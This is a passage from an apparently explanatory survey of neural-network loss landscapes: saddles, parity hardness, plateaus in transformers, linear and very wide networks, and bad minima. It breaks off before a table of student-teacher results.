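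It also gives no time limit. Du and co-authors showed in 2017 that ordinary gradient descent can take exponentially long, using a function with saddles that it must pass one after another. While descent is near the first saddle, its position along the exit direction from the second shrinks towards zero. It therefore arrives almost exactly on the path leading into the second saddle and takes longer to leave. If the upward and downward curvatures are equally strong, the total time roughly doubles with each saddle, so passing 20 saddles takes about half a million times as long as passing the first.

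A little random noise prevents this, because a small kick at each saddle restores the lost distance. Ge and co-authors proved in 2015 that gradient descent with added noise reaches a local minimum if every critical point is either a minimum or has a direction of negative curvature, and that the number of steps grows at most polynomially with the dimension. In 2017, Jin and co-authors improved the bound for gradient descent with occasional random kicks, showing that the number of steps grows at most as a power of the logarithm of the dimension. In the two-parameter network, a kick that moves a + b from zero to 0.001 lets gradient descent escape the saddle in about 70 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

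These theorems assume noise in every direction. SGD's noise can lack a component in the direction that leads out, as it did in the two-parameter network. In larger networks it usually has one, but the theorems don't guarantee that.

Noise can also move training out of a minimum. If a valley has curvature λ, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from its floor by 1 − ηλ, so once ηλ exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and the loss spikes. Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analysed this in a network with one hidden layer, trained on one random example at a time. An example with a large input makes the valley effectively steeper, so a run of such examples can start a spike even if the average example would not. They proved that, apart from exponentially unlikely events, large spikes are the only way for this network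 to leave a sharp minimum for a flatter one. In one of their examples, the probability of a spike is still around 0.25 for a network with 10¹² hidden units. Every minimum in their model has zero loss, so the result is about which good minimum SGD ends in and doesn't show that noise can move training out of a bad one.

### A landscape full of saddles and bad minima

The single neuron with 20 inputs from the previous section is a useful test of the counting argument. Each weight contributes two valleys and a ridge, which gives 3²⁰ critical points, about 3.5 billion, of which only about a million are minima. Other critical points outnumber minima by more than 3,000 to one, and the ratio increases with each added input. The curvatures in different directions at a randomly chosen critical point are also independent, as the popular argument assumes.

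Yet almost every random start leads to a bad minimum. A typical run leaves about six of the 20 weights in their worse valley, with a total error of around 2.7, compared with 1.3 at the global minimum. Saddles don't prevent this, because gradient descent keeps going down until it reaches a minimum, however rare minima are among the critical points. The result depends on how high the minima are and how many starting points lead to each.

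So the popular argument fails even where its assumptions hold. The physicists' version fails here for a different reason. Its conclusion depends on high minima being rare, which is true of random Gaussian functions but not of this neuron. The neuron's weights don't interact, so changing one can't move another out of its local minimum.

A rising curve of loss against index doesn't rule out such a landscape either. In this neuron, the average error rises from about 3.6 at the minima to 6.4 at the single maximum, because ridges are higher than valleys. A thorough search that found no minima at high loss would count as evidence against such a landscape.

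Real networks are less artificial than this neuron, and their weights interact. But the data and the network's design also give their landscapes structure, and nobody has shown that high minima are as rare in these landscapes as they are in a random Gaussian function.

### What the early searches found

The 2014 searches may not have been thorough. Bray and Dean had already warned that a search started from specially prepared points may find an unrepresentative sample of critical points. In *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (2019), Frye, Wadia and DeWeese tested several search methods on a network without non-linear functions, whose critical points are known exactly. The methods recovered some features of the landscape correctly but did not sample the critical points evenly. The points they found resembled true critical points only when the gradient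 was extremely close to zero.

Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, described a further problem that arises with non-linear networks. Methods for finding critical points can stop where the gradient is not zero. One family of these methods minimises ½|∇L|², half the squared length of the gradient. The slope of that quantity is H∇L, which is zero at a critical point but also wherever the loss has no curvature along the direction of the gradient. Newton's method also stops at such places, which Frye and colleagues call gradient-flat.

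Their example, reduced to one variable, is the function x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x. Its slope is x³ − 6x + 9, which is zero only at the minimum, x = −3. But the slope also has a local minimum at x = √2, where it is about 3.3. A search for zero slope that starts to the right of √2 can get stuck at that point, since a small move either way makes the slope larger. Gradient descent would continue past that point to −3.

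On the linear network, a good version of Newton's method found true critical points, and the loss rose with the index in line with the exact formulas. When Frye and colleagues accepted points where the gradient was merely small, the relation was badly wrong. They then added non-linear functions to the same network and kept the same data. None of the runs showed the sudden fast convergence that Newton's method has near a true critical point, and the final gradients were many orders of magnitude larger. In a deep network, the method frequently encountered gradient-flat regions, and the relation between loss and index there looked strikingly like the one reported in 2014.

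Frye and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies may have found gradient-flat regions instead of critical points. They could not establish this for the 2014 experiments, partly because Dauphin and colleagues had not reported how small a gradient they required. But the possibility means the rising curve is no longer good evidence about where a network's minima are.

Gradient-flat regions are common because network Hessians have many eigenvalues at or near zero. These eigenvalues also make the index hard to measure. Choromanska and colleagues treated every eigenvalue smaller than 0.001 in magnitude as zero, and a different cut-off could reclassify some of their minima as saddles. The coin-toss picture assumes that every direction curves either up or down, so it doesn't cover directions with zero curvature. Along a nearly flat direction, the loss may fall, stay about the same, or rise a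 little further on, and the second derivatives don't show which.

### What survives

The mathematics of random functions and of escape from saddles is sound. In a large class of high-dimensional functions, local minima at high loss are extremely rare, which is a good reason not to assume that a network stuck at a high loss is in one. The mathematics does not give the probability that a particular network has such a minimum, because that depends on the network and its data. Adding parameters does not always help, as the single neuron shows, but it may help when the extra parameters give a network more ways to fit the same data.

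Dauphin and colleagues' stalled networks are better evidence than their search for critical points, because they show that a lower loss was achievable, whatever kind of point the networks had stalled at. A different way of taking steps reached it quickly. A saddle would explain this, but so would a long gentle slope, since their method also speeds up progress along directions with little curvature. Measuring the Hessian at the stall could help to distinguish the two. A clearly negative eigenvalue would prove that the network is not at a minimum, but a smallest eigenvalue close to zero would be inconclusive.

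## Slow saddles and functions that gradient descent cannot find

Gradient descent escapes a saddle fairly quickly if some direction curves clearly downwards. But it can still fail on a landscape with no bad minima. The gradient may be almost the same whatever the target is, or the path down may start so flat that following it takes impractically long. People who hold this third view usually start with parity, a function that is trivial to compute but can be extremely hard for gradient descent to learn.

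### Parity

A parity function takes a string of n bits and outputs 1 if a chosen set of positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. If the chosen positions are 1, 3 and 4, the string 10110 gives 1 and the string 10010 gives 0. The learner isn't told which positions were chosen and has to work out the rule from random strings and their correct outputs.

One hidden layer of about 1.5n ReLUs can represent any parity on n bits. Each example gives a linear equation (modulo 2) about which bits count, so Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, typically finds the rule from slightly more than n examples. The difficulty is therefore not a lack of capacity or data.

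The function is hard to find because a partly correct choice of positions does no better than guessing. Suppose the correct positions are 1, 3 and 4 and a network uses 1, 3 and 5. Its output is right only when bits 4 and 5 are equal, which is half the time. The same is true of every other wrong choice, however close it is.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound on the gradient. Write p for the network's output, h for the target and w for one of the weights. With the squared loss, the slope with respect to w, averaged over all inputs, is

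E[p · ∂p/∂w] − E[h · ∂p/∂w]

Only the second term depends on the target. It is the correlation between h and ∂p/∂w, which at any given setting of the weights is a fixed function of the input. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of this function's correlations with all 2ⁿ of them add up to no more than its own mean square. It can therefore correlate noticeably with only a few of them. Taking all the weights together, the variance of the gradient from one target to another is at most

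G² / 2ⁿ

where G² is the mean squared length of the gradient of the output. For n = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically about 1/30,000 of G. For n = 50, it is about the size of the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic.

The argument does not depend on the architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with 10n hidden ReLUs on n-bit inputs, more than enough to represent the target function. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. The researchers note that these failures do not seem to come from local minima or saddle points.

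The bound applies when the designer doesn't know which positions count. If the designer knows that all the bits count, a suitable recurrent network can learn the function. The bound also assumes that the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose instead that each bit is 0 with probability 95%, and that ten positions count. With bits and outputs written as +1 and −1, each of those ten bits has a correlation (the average of the product) of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 with the output, while every other bit has 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31, and gradient descent can use that difference. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the problem to any large class of almost pairwise independent targets and to any regular loss, again unless someone carefully tunes the input distribution.

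### Statistical queries

An older, more general theorem gives the same conclusion. In a statistical query, a learner chooses a quantity that can be computed from a single example and receives its average over all examples, to within a small error. Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that no learner restricted to such queries can learn parities efficiently. Unlike the NP-completeness results, his proof doesn't rely on an unproved assumption.

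Each component of the loss gradient is an average over examples, so gradient descent with limited precision is a statistical-query method, whatever the network, and Kearns's theorem applies to it. The theorem doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination, which uses each example exactly instead of averaging. For the same reason, a few wrong labels ruin Gaussian elimination. Researchers believe that noisy parities are hard for every method to learn, and several cryptographic schemes depend on this being true.

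It is less clear whether SGD fails, because a gradient from one example can reveal that example's label. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, stressed that a gradient that hardly depends on the target strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that SGD fails, because the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on a list of random inputs. They also showed that SGD on one example at a time can simulate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination.

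*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that what SGD can learn depends on the batch size and the precision of the gradient. Let b be the number of examples in each batch and ρ the precision of the gradient after limiting each entry to between −1 and 1. If b is well above log(n)/ρ², SGD with a polynomial number of weights and steps can do no more than statistical queries can. If b is below 1/(8ρ), it can imitate any method that learns from samples. With a precision of 0.001, SGD can do this with batches of up to about 125 examples, but not with batches of many millions. Gradient descent on the full dataset has a similar boundary.

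With a precision of 10⁻⁷, the limit 1/(8ρ) is over a million examples, so the impossibility theorem doesn't strictly cover much ordinary training. But the networks that use this exception are contrived, with circuits that run another learning algorithm and gradient steps that only feed it data. There is no reason to expect a standard network with random initial weights to behave this way, and the failure at 30 bits suggests that it doesn't.

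### Saddles with no downward curvature

Kearns's theorem shows that gradient descent must fail on some parities without showing what the failure looks like on the landscape. Degenerate saddles are one candidate. Extend the two-parameter network to a product of n weights:

L = ½(1 − w₁w₂⋯wₙ)²

The origin is a critical point with loss ½. For n = 2 it has a direction of negative curvature. For n = 3 or more the Hessian at the origin is zero, and the loss falls only if all n weights change, because the product stays at zero while any weight is zero.

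Suppose all the weights start at the same small positive value s. They stay equal, and with very small steps they grow at the rate

ds/dt = sⁿ⁻¹(1 − sⁿ)

The bracket is close to 1 until the end. Without it, the time to grow from s₀ to 1 is ln(1/s₀) for two weights and (s₀⁻⁽ⁿ⁻²⁾ − 1)/(n − 2) for n > 2 weights.

| Number of weights | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
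| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10²³ |

At a learning rate of 0.1, one unit of time is ten steps, so ten weights that start at 0.01 need about 10¹⁶ steps. The path from this start runs downhill all the way to a global minimum, but the loss would fall too slowly for anyone to notice.

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that in larger networks with two layers and no non-linear functions, gradient descent passes a series of saddles and spends about as long near each one as the logarithmic wait for two weights. With more factors, the wait grows as a power of 1/s₀, so it depends strongly on the starting size. Ten weights that start at 0.5 need only about 32 units.

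The polynomial-time guarantees for noisy gradient descent don't extend far beyond saddles with negative curvature. Anandkumar and Ge showed in 2016 that, even for well-behaved functions, it can be NP-hard to find a point from which the loss falls no faster than the fifth power of the distance in any direction.

### A landscape without traps that contains parity

Proofs that a model has no bad minima used to have an obvious weakness as evidence, because they usually covered models in which nothing is hard to learn. Networks without non-linear activations, for instance, can compute only linear functions. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied a model that can express parity but is still simple enough for proofs about its whole landscape.

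Their model, the tree tensor network, takes short lists of numbers as inputs. Each node combines the lists it receives into a new list and passes that towards the root. Each number in the new list is a weighted sum of products, and each product contains one number from every incoming list. The weights are the node's parameters. The network has no ReLUs, so all its non-linearity comes from these products. A tree without branches is a linear network, and if its lists also have length 1, it is the product of n weights described above.

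Bits can be encoded by writing 0 as (1, 0) and 1 as (0, 1). A node with two inputs then has a table of eight weights, and it can act as any two-input logic gate if those weights are set to the right zeros and ones. A tree of n − 1 gates that each output 1 when exactly one input is 1 computes the parity of all n bits. Such trees can also compute the parity of any subset of the bits. The model can therefore represent the functions in Kearns's theorem, but gradient descent cannot learn all of them in a polynomial number of steps.

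The main theorem is that every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum with zero loss. A setting is minimum-norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. In the two-parameter network, (1, 1) is minimum-norm, with a sum of 2, and (2, ½) is not, because it computes the same function with a sum of 4.25. The restriction is milder than it sounds, because training in very small steps never leaves the minimum-norm settings if it starts at one. Furman and colleagues show this by extending the law that keeps a² − b² constant in the two-parameter network to every internal connection in a tree.

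Their proof shows what the remaining critical points look like. At any critical point that isn't a global minimum, some connections carry fewer independent signals than they have room for. Take a connected group of such connections, and let N be the number of nodes they join. At a minimum-norm setting, the nodes at both ends of each spare channel ignore it completely. If only some of the N nodes start to use the spare channels, the signal reaches a node that ignores it and has no effect. If all N change at once by an amount t, the output changes by tᴺU, where U is a pattern that one can choose freely from a certain family. The change in the loss is then proportional to

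tᴺ⟨R, U⟩ + ½t²ᴺ‖U‖²

where R is the current error, the output minus the target. Some U in the family makes ⟨R, U⟩ negative, and for small t the first term outweighs the second, so the loss falls. The point is therefore a saddle, and the more nodes have to move together, the flatter the way down can be.

A second result drops the minimum-norm condition. From any setting that isn't optimal, a continuous path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising. The path may begin with a long level stretch, however, and the loss has no slope there to move gradient descent along it. Furman and colleagues give an example with three leaves. The squared weights sum to 14, although 8 would be enough for the same function, and the excess weights create a bad local minimum. Adding the missing part of the target requires three sets of weights to grow together, which lowers the loss by an amount that grows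 with the cube of the change. Growing them also produces unwanted outputs, which raise the loss by an amount that grows with the square, so for small changes the loss rises overall.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would remove the superfluous ones. In the limit of very small steps, it shrinks any imbalance between neighbouring nodes exponentially. But with three or more factors, it also turns the flat saddle at the origin into a local minimum of the penalised loss, because for small weights the penalty outweighs the gain from a larger product. For example, three weights that start at 0.01 shrink to zero if the decay rate is 0.02. The theorem is about the loss without the penalty.

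For parity on n bits, Furman and colleagues examine the setting in which every weight is ½. The network then gives "odd" and "even" the same score of ½ for every input. They prove that this is a saddle of order at least n/2, meaning that near it the loss can fall no faster than

distance^(n/2 + 1)

This is because each of the n/2 leaf nodes reads two bits and, at this setting, ignores their values. As long as one leaf ignores its bits, the output cannot correlate with the parity of all the bits, however much the other nodes change. The loss cannot fall until all the leaves and the root have moved. With 64 bits the exponent is 33, so moving a tenth of a unit away from this setting lowers the loss by at most a constant times 10⁻³³. The true exponent may be higher. Furman and colleagues conjecture that it is n − 2, which they checked numerically for 4 and 8 bits.

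The theorem about minima requires that some setting of the network fit the target exactly, that the loss be the squared loss averaged over all inputs, and that the connections form a tree. Bad minima can appear when the network can't fit the target exactly. They can also appear in networks with a ring of connections, even very large ones. Other losses can create new critical points. Furman and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to verify the theorem about minima and the one about unused capacity. Writing the proofs in Lean exposed one overlooked case, in which the target is zero everywhere.

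Tree tensor networks are much simpler than the networks people use. Each input enters the tree at a single place, whereas an ordinary network sends it to many units. Small ReLU networks also still have bad minima. The result shows that a model can represent functions gradient descent can't learn and yet have no bad minima among the minimum-norm settings that training keeps to.

The flat saddle is a less certain explanation for the failure on parity. Kearns's theorem is about the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, whereas the saddle result is about the parity of all of them, which is one fixed function. Furman and colleagues also don't prove that training passes close enough to the saddle to get stuck. They note that noise might move training off the saddle by chance, as there is no barrier to cross.

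### Hidden progress on sparse parities

Gradient descent can learn parity if only a few bits count. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network, including ordinary ReLU networks and single neurons with oscillating outputs, on parities of k bits out of n, with n up to 30 and k up to 4. For each of the 15 main designs, at least a fifth of the runs at some learning rate reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Small transformers did so too with larger batches. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, close to the minimum that statistical-query theory allows.

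In almost all of these designs, accuracy stayed near chance for most of the run and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues found good evidence that this rise did not come from a random search eventually getting lucky. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, whereas a random search would sometimes find the answer at once. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network was trained on. Very wide networks weren't much faster, although a random search should speed up with more units searching in parallel.

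The explanation starts from a single ReLU whose weights are all 1. With inputs written as +1 and −1, the ReLU is on when their sum is positive, so its on/off signal is a majority vote of the inputs. The average gradient for each bit depends on how strongly this vote correlates with a product of bits, which has k − 1 bits if the bit is relevant to the target and k + 1 if it isn't. A majority vote correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits, so the relevant bits get larger gradients.

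With four relevant bits out of 101, the gradient is about 0.0004 for a relevant bit and 0.00001 for any other. The ratio is more than 30 to 1, but it takes several million examples to distinguish a signal of 0.0004 from the noise. SGD accumulates this signal step by step, so the weights move steadily in the right direction during the plateau. This movement is measurable, even though it doesn't show in the loss or the accuracy.

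Barak and colleagues also analysed a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums. Each sum covers its own block of bits, only one of which is relevant. On average, each relevant weight grows in proportion to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, which is the equation of the degenerate saddle, ds/dt = sᵏ⁻¹. The network does better than guessing only once the relevant weights stand out against all the others, and by then they are growing so fast that training soon finishes. With four relevant bits out of 100, very roughly 4% of the training time comes after the plateau.

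None of this contradicts Kearns's theorem, because the cost still rises exponentially with the number of relevant bits.

### Staircases and leaps

Some targets with many relevant bits are easy because parts of them are useful on their own. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four unknown bits out of d, again written as +1 and −1:

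z₁z₂z₃z₄
z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

The single product is a sparse parity, and SGD needs about d³ steps to learn it. The sum looks more complicated but takes only about d steps. With 100 bits, that is a million steps versus a hundred, ignoring constant factors. The term z₁ correlates with a single bit, so the network learns that bit right away. Once the network's output depends on z₁, the term z₁z₂ gives z₂ a clear gradient, and each later term does the same for the next bit.

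The leap of a function measures the largest step in the best such staircase. Put the terms in an order, count how many new variables each term introduces, and take the largest count; the leap is the smallest value that any order gives. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ the counts are 1, 2 and 4, so the leap is 4. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD on fresh random examples needs about

d^max(leap − 1, 1)

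steps, apart from logarithmic factors and exceptional coefficients. They proved a version for a class of functions with normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks, separate training of each layer and some other changes to SGD. Their simulation with ordinary SGD trained 300 neurons on a four-term staircase with 100 input bits. The error fell in steps, one for each term, with a plateau before each large leap.

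They call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Training pauses near a saddle, the network learns one more component, and training moves on to the next saddle. Furman and colleagues point out that the number of nodes that must change together in the tree tensor networks plays a similar role to the size of the leap.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) traces the idea that learning pauses at saddles to work from 1995 on plateaus in which hidden units all do the same job before they specialise. It also cites experiments in which image classifiers, including vision transformers, learned in visible steps when researchers varied settings such as the size of the initial weights.

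In practice, the training signal matters as much as the network for what can be learned. Adding the halfway term z₁⋯zₖ to the target z₁⋯z₂ₖ cuts the number of steps from about d²ᵏ⁻¹ to dᵏ⁻¹ (for k of at least 2). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already seen the same effect with images. Each input was k pictures of a sloping line, and the network had to output whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. When it was also given the slope of each line during training, it learned the task in 2,500 steps. With only the final answer, it made no visible progress in 20,000 steps once k was large.

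### Plateaus in transformers

Intermediate results also help transformers, the architecture behind large language models, with parity. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that small transformers trained to write out a chain of intermediate steps computed parity perfectly at every length from 8 to 256 bits. When the experimenters erased the chain, accuracy dropped to about 50%. Transformers without a chain learned the task only when training gave them a target at each position, the parity of the bits up to that point, in addition to the final answer. With these targets, they succeeded in 15 of 18 runs. The targets form a staircase with a leap of 1, which probably explains why they help.

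Two theoretical results fit this. Hahn and Rofin showed that a transformer's loss landscape is very steep on parity when the model computes the answer without intermediate steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a favourable learning bound for parity on all the bits with a chain of thought and a much weaker one without it, though a weak bound doesn't prove that learning fails.

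Plateaus also appear on tasks closer to language. An n-gram model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the n − 1 tokens before it. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) trains transformers to infer such a model from the text in front of them. With 4-grams, the test loss plateaus at the levels that simpler models using fewer preceding tokens would achieve. The paper proves that the gradient is close to zero at parameter settings corresponding to these simpler models. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) analyses a related case in which some earlier positions matter more than others. The attention heads, which select the earlier tokens to use, learn these positions in stages.

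As with sparse parity, the model can change a lot while its loss barely changes. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) studies shallow transformers on tasks such as adding up numbers in a moving window. During the plateau, the transformers had learned part of the solution and tended to produce degenerate outputs. Their attention patterns improved gradually before the loss suddenly fell.

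A nearly stationary point can behave very differently from a stationary one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines the move from a simple solution to a better one that requires two parts of the network to work together. To a first approximation, the loss near the simple solution depends only on the product of two parameters, as at an ordinary saddle. A more careful calculation also finds small slopes, which determine how long the plateau lasts.

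For the product of three weights, each starting at 0.01, adding a constant push of 0.01 to each weight's growth rate cuts the wait from 99 units to about 14. Natural data may often provide such small pushes, since few real tasks make partial solutions as useless as parity does. This could partly explain why extreme flatness is rarer in practice than in the worst case, but it remains a conjecture.

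It is also unclear how far the saddle picture extends to large models. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), it applies most directly to early learning and to simple or low-dimensional settings. In larger networks, the effects of saddles mix with noise and high-dimensional effects, which can also produce sudden transitions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the connection between saddles and the specialisation of attention heads is not yet established in realistic transformers. It also describes controlled experiments in which many heads improved gradually but together produced a sharp change in performance. A sudden gain in ability after a long plateau therefore does not by itself show that training has just left a saddle.

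## Whether extra parameters remove bad minima

Rumelhart and colleagues suspected that bad minima come from having too few parameters. If so, large networks should have almost none. Mathematicians have proved this for some kinds of network and disproved it for others. Even in networks that have bad minima at every size, extra units can make gradient descent much less likely to end in one.

### Linear networks

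The cleanest positive result is for networks with only linear layers. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that, under mild conditions on the data, such a network has no bad local minima under the squared loss if it has one hidden layer that is narrower than its input and output. They conjectured the same for deeper networks, and Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved it for any depth and any layer widths.

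*Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (Lu and Kawaguchi, 2017) gives a simpler proof. A linear network multiplies its input by one table of weights after another, which is equivalent to multiplying it once by their product, R. The loss depends on the layers only through R, so the proof compares the loss as a function of the layers' weights with the loss as a function of R.

Lu and Kawaguchi first show that depth adds no new minima. The narrowest layer limits the rank of R, which is the number of independent signals R can carry. If R has the highest rank allowed, small changes in the layers can produce any small change in R that respects the limit. So if no small change in the layers lowers the loss, no such change in R does either. If R has a lower rank at some local minimum, they show that another local minimum with the same loss and the highest allowed rank lies right next to it, and the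 same argument applies there.

The rest of the proof shows that the loss has no bad minima as a function of R. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, R can be any table, and finding the best one is an ordinary least-squares problem, which is convex. A narrower layer makes the problem non-convex, but it still has no bad minima.

In the two-parameter network, R is the product ab, and the origin is not a local minimum. If it were, all points close enough to it with the same loss would also be local minima, including points where a is tiny but nonzero and b is zero. But at those points a small change in b lowers the loss.

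*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the theorem to every convex, differentiable loss, as long as the hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input or all at least as wide as the output. If the loss isn't differentiable everywhere, bad minima can exist.

Linear networks trained with the squared loss have no bad local minima even when they are narrow, so extra parameters are not the reason. Having no bad minima also doesn't make training fast. Kawaguchi showed that linear networks with two or more hidden layers have saddles without negative curvature, like the one that delays training for a product of three weights. He extended his result on minima to ReLU networks only by assuming, as Choromanska and colleagues had, that whether a path through the network is active does not depend on the input or the weights. This assumption makes the average output linear in the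 input, so the result doesn't cover real ReLU networks.

### Fitting every example with a very wide network

In 2018 several groups proved that gradient descent can train wide ReLU networks to zero loss. The proofs show that a randomly initialised network starts so close to a global minimum that training reaches it before it can get stuck. They do not rule out bad minima elsewhere.

Let uᵢ be the network's output for example i and yᵢ the desired output. With the squared loss and very small steps, the outputs change at the rate

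duᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ (yⱼ − uⱼ)

Hᵢⱼ is the dot product of the gradient of the output for example i and the gradient of the output for example j, both taken with respect to the weights. It measures how much a step that raises the output for j also raises the output for i. Jacot and co-authors introduced this quantity in 2018 and called it the neural tangent kernel. If H stayed constant and all its eigenvalues were positive, every error would shrink exponentially and the loss would go to zero.

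H does change during training, but only slightly if the network is wide. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) studied a network with m hidden ReLUs, each with an output weight of 1/√m or −1/√m. If every unit's response changes by 1/√m in the helpful direction, the network's output changes by m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. With a million units, each response therefore has to change by only about 0.001 for the output to change by 1, whereas a unit's initial weights are typically around 1. Such small changes switch hardly any ReLUs on or off, and H depends only on which units are on for which examples.

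Du and colleagues proved that training reaches zero loss with probability at least 1 − δ if no two inputs are parallel and the number of hidden units is at least of the order of

n⁶ / (λ₀⁴ δ³)

where n is the number of examples and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H for an infinitely wide network. For inputs of length 1, λ₀ is at most ½, so the bound is always larger than n⁶. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, n⁶ is about 5 × 10²⁸.

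*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proved a similar theorem for deep networks, including convolutional and residual ones, and for SGD. The required width is a polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between two examples. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song acknowledge that the polynomial is large, mostly because they make worst-case assumptions about the kinks of the ReLU. Later proofs require far fewer parameters. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) showed that, for networks with one hidden layer and smooth units, it is enough for the number of parameters to exceed roughly the square of the number of examples. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training examples, that is roughly 3.6 billion parameters.

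### Why fixed features are a poor model

The guarantee depends on the weights hardly moving, and this also restricts what the network can learn. Close to the initial weights θ₀, the output is approximately

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The entries of ∇f(θ₀) act as features of the input. The random initial weights determine these features before training, which only sets their coefficients. In practice, however, a network's hidden units change a great deal during training. Those of an image classifier, for instance, come to respond to edges, textures and parts of objects.

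The staircase functions from the previous section show that a method with fixed features can need far more examples than SGD. One such function is z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, where the z's are four unknown bits out of 100. SGD learns it quickly because each term helps it find the next one. A method with fixed features doesn't get this help, because given N examples, it can only combine N functions that do not depend on the desired outputs. There are about 3.9 million possible four-bit products, all uncorrelated, so on average the method captures at most a share N/3,900,000 of the last term. It needs about two million examples to capture half of that term.

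Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite a later result of their own, a guarantee for three-layer residual networks that provably no kernel method can match. The theorems about very wide networks also hold for any desired outputs, including random ones, so a network that reaches zero loss in this way has not necessarily learned a rule that works on new cases.

### Bad minima at any width

Wide ReLU networks have bad minima, and three training examples are enough to create one. Suppose a network has to output |x| for the inputs −1, 0 and 1, and the loss is half the summed squared error. Each hidden unit computes max(0, wx + b). If every unit has w = 0 and b = 1, all the units are on for all three inputs, and some choice of output weights makes the output ⅔ everywhere. After any small change in the weights, all the units are still on, so the outputs still lie on a straight line. No straight line fits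 the three examples better than the constant ⅔, so no small change lowers the loss of ⅓. Yet the sum of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), would fit the examples perfectly. The same argument applies to a network with any number of hidden units from two up.

Christof and Kowalczyk proved in 2022 that a network with a single output has infinitely many bad local minima for every target that is not a linear function plus a constant. This holds whenever the activation function has a straight segment, as the ReLU does, and every hidden layer has at least two units. Smooth activation functions can also produce bad minima. Ding, Li and Sun showed in 2019 that, for a very broad class of non-linear activation functions and typical inputs, some choice of desired outputs creates bad minima however wide the network is. This contradicted a theorem from 1995 that researchers had often cited as proof that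 sufficiently wide networks have none.

A weaker statement does hold. Around 2018 several groups proved that networks with a hidden layer at least as wide as the number of examples have no bad valleys, meaning that from any setting of the weights, some continuous path leads to the lowest possible loss, or arbitrarily close to it, without the loss ever rising. The network above is an example if it has three units. If their output weights are ⅔, 0 and 0, the second and third units have no effect on the output, so one can turn them into max(0, x) and max(0, −x) while the loss stays at ⅓. The loss then falls to zero as the output weights move steadily from (⅔, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 1). In the general proof, one similarly shifts a redundant unit's contribution to the others, then changes that unit into a more useful one. As in the tree tensor networks, gradient descent has no slope to follow along the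 level part of the path.

The three examples also satisfy the conditions of Du and colleagues' theorem, if the bias counts as the weight of a constant input. Gradient descent therefore fits a wide enough network to them from almost every random start, even though the network's loss landscape contains bad minima. If all the weights and biases start from a standard normal distribution, each unit has a 50% chance that its kink lies outside the range from −1 to 1, so that its outputs for the three inputs lie on a straight line. The chance that this is true of all m units is 2⁻ᵐ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 units. Extra units don't remove this kind of bad minimum, but they make gradient descent very unlikely to end up in one.

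### Students and teachers

The wide-network theorems compare a network's width with the number of examples, but one can also compare it with the complexity of what the network has to learn. In the student and teacher setting, a fixed teacher network produces the desired outputs for random inputs, and a student network learns to reproduce them. The student has unlimited training data, and if it has at least as many hidden units as the teacher, it can reach zero loss by copying the teacher's weights.

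In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir used networks that simply add up the outputs of their ReLUs. The inputs were normally distributed, and the weight vectors of the teacher's units were at right angles to each other. For each combination of sizes, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts. With up to five units in each network, they found no bad minima. For larger teachers, the share of runs that ended in a bad minimum was as follows:

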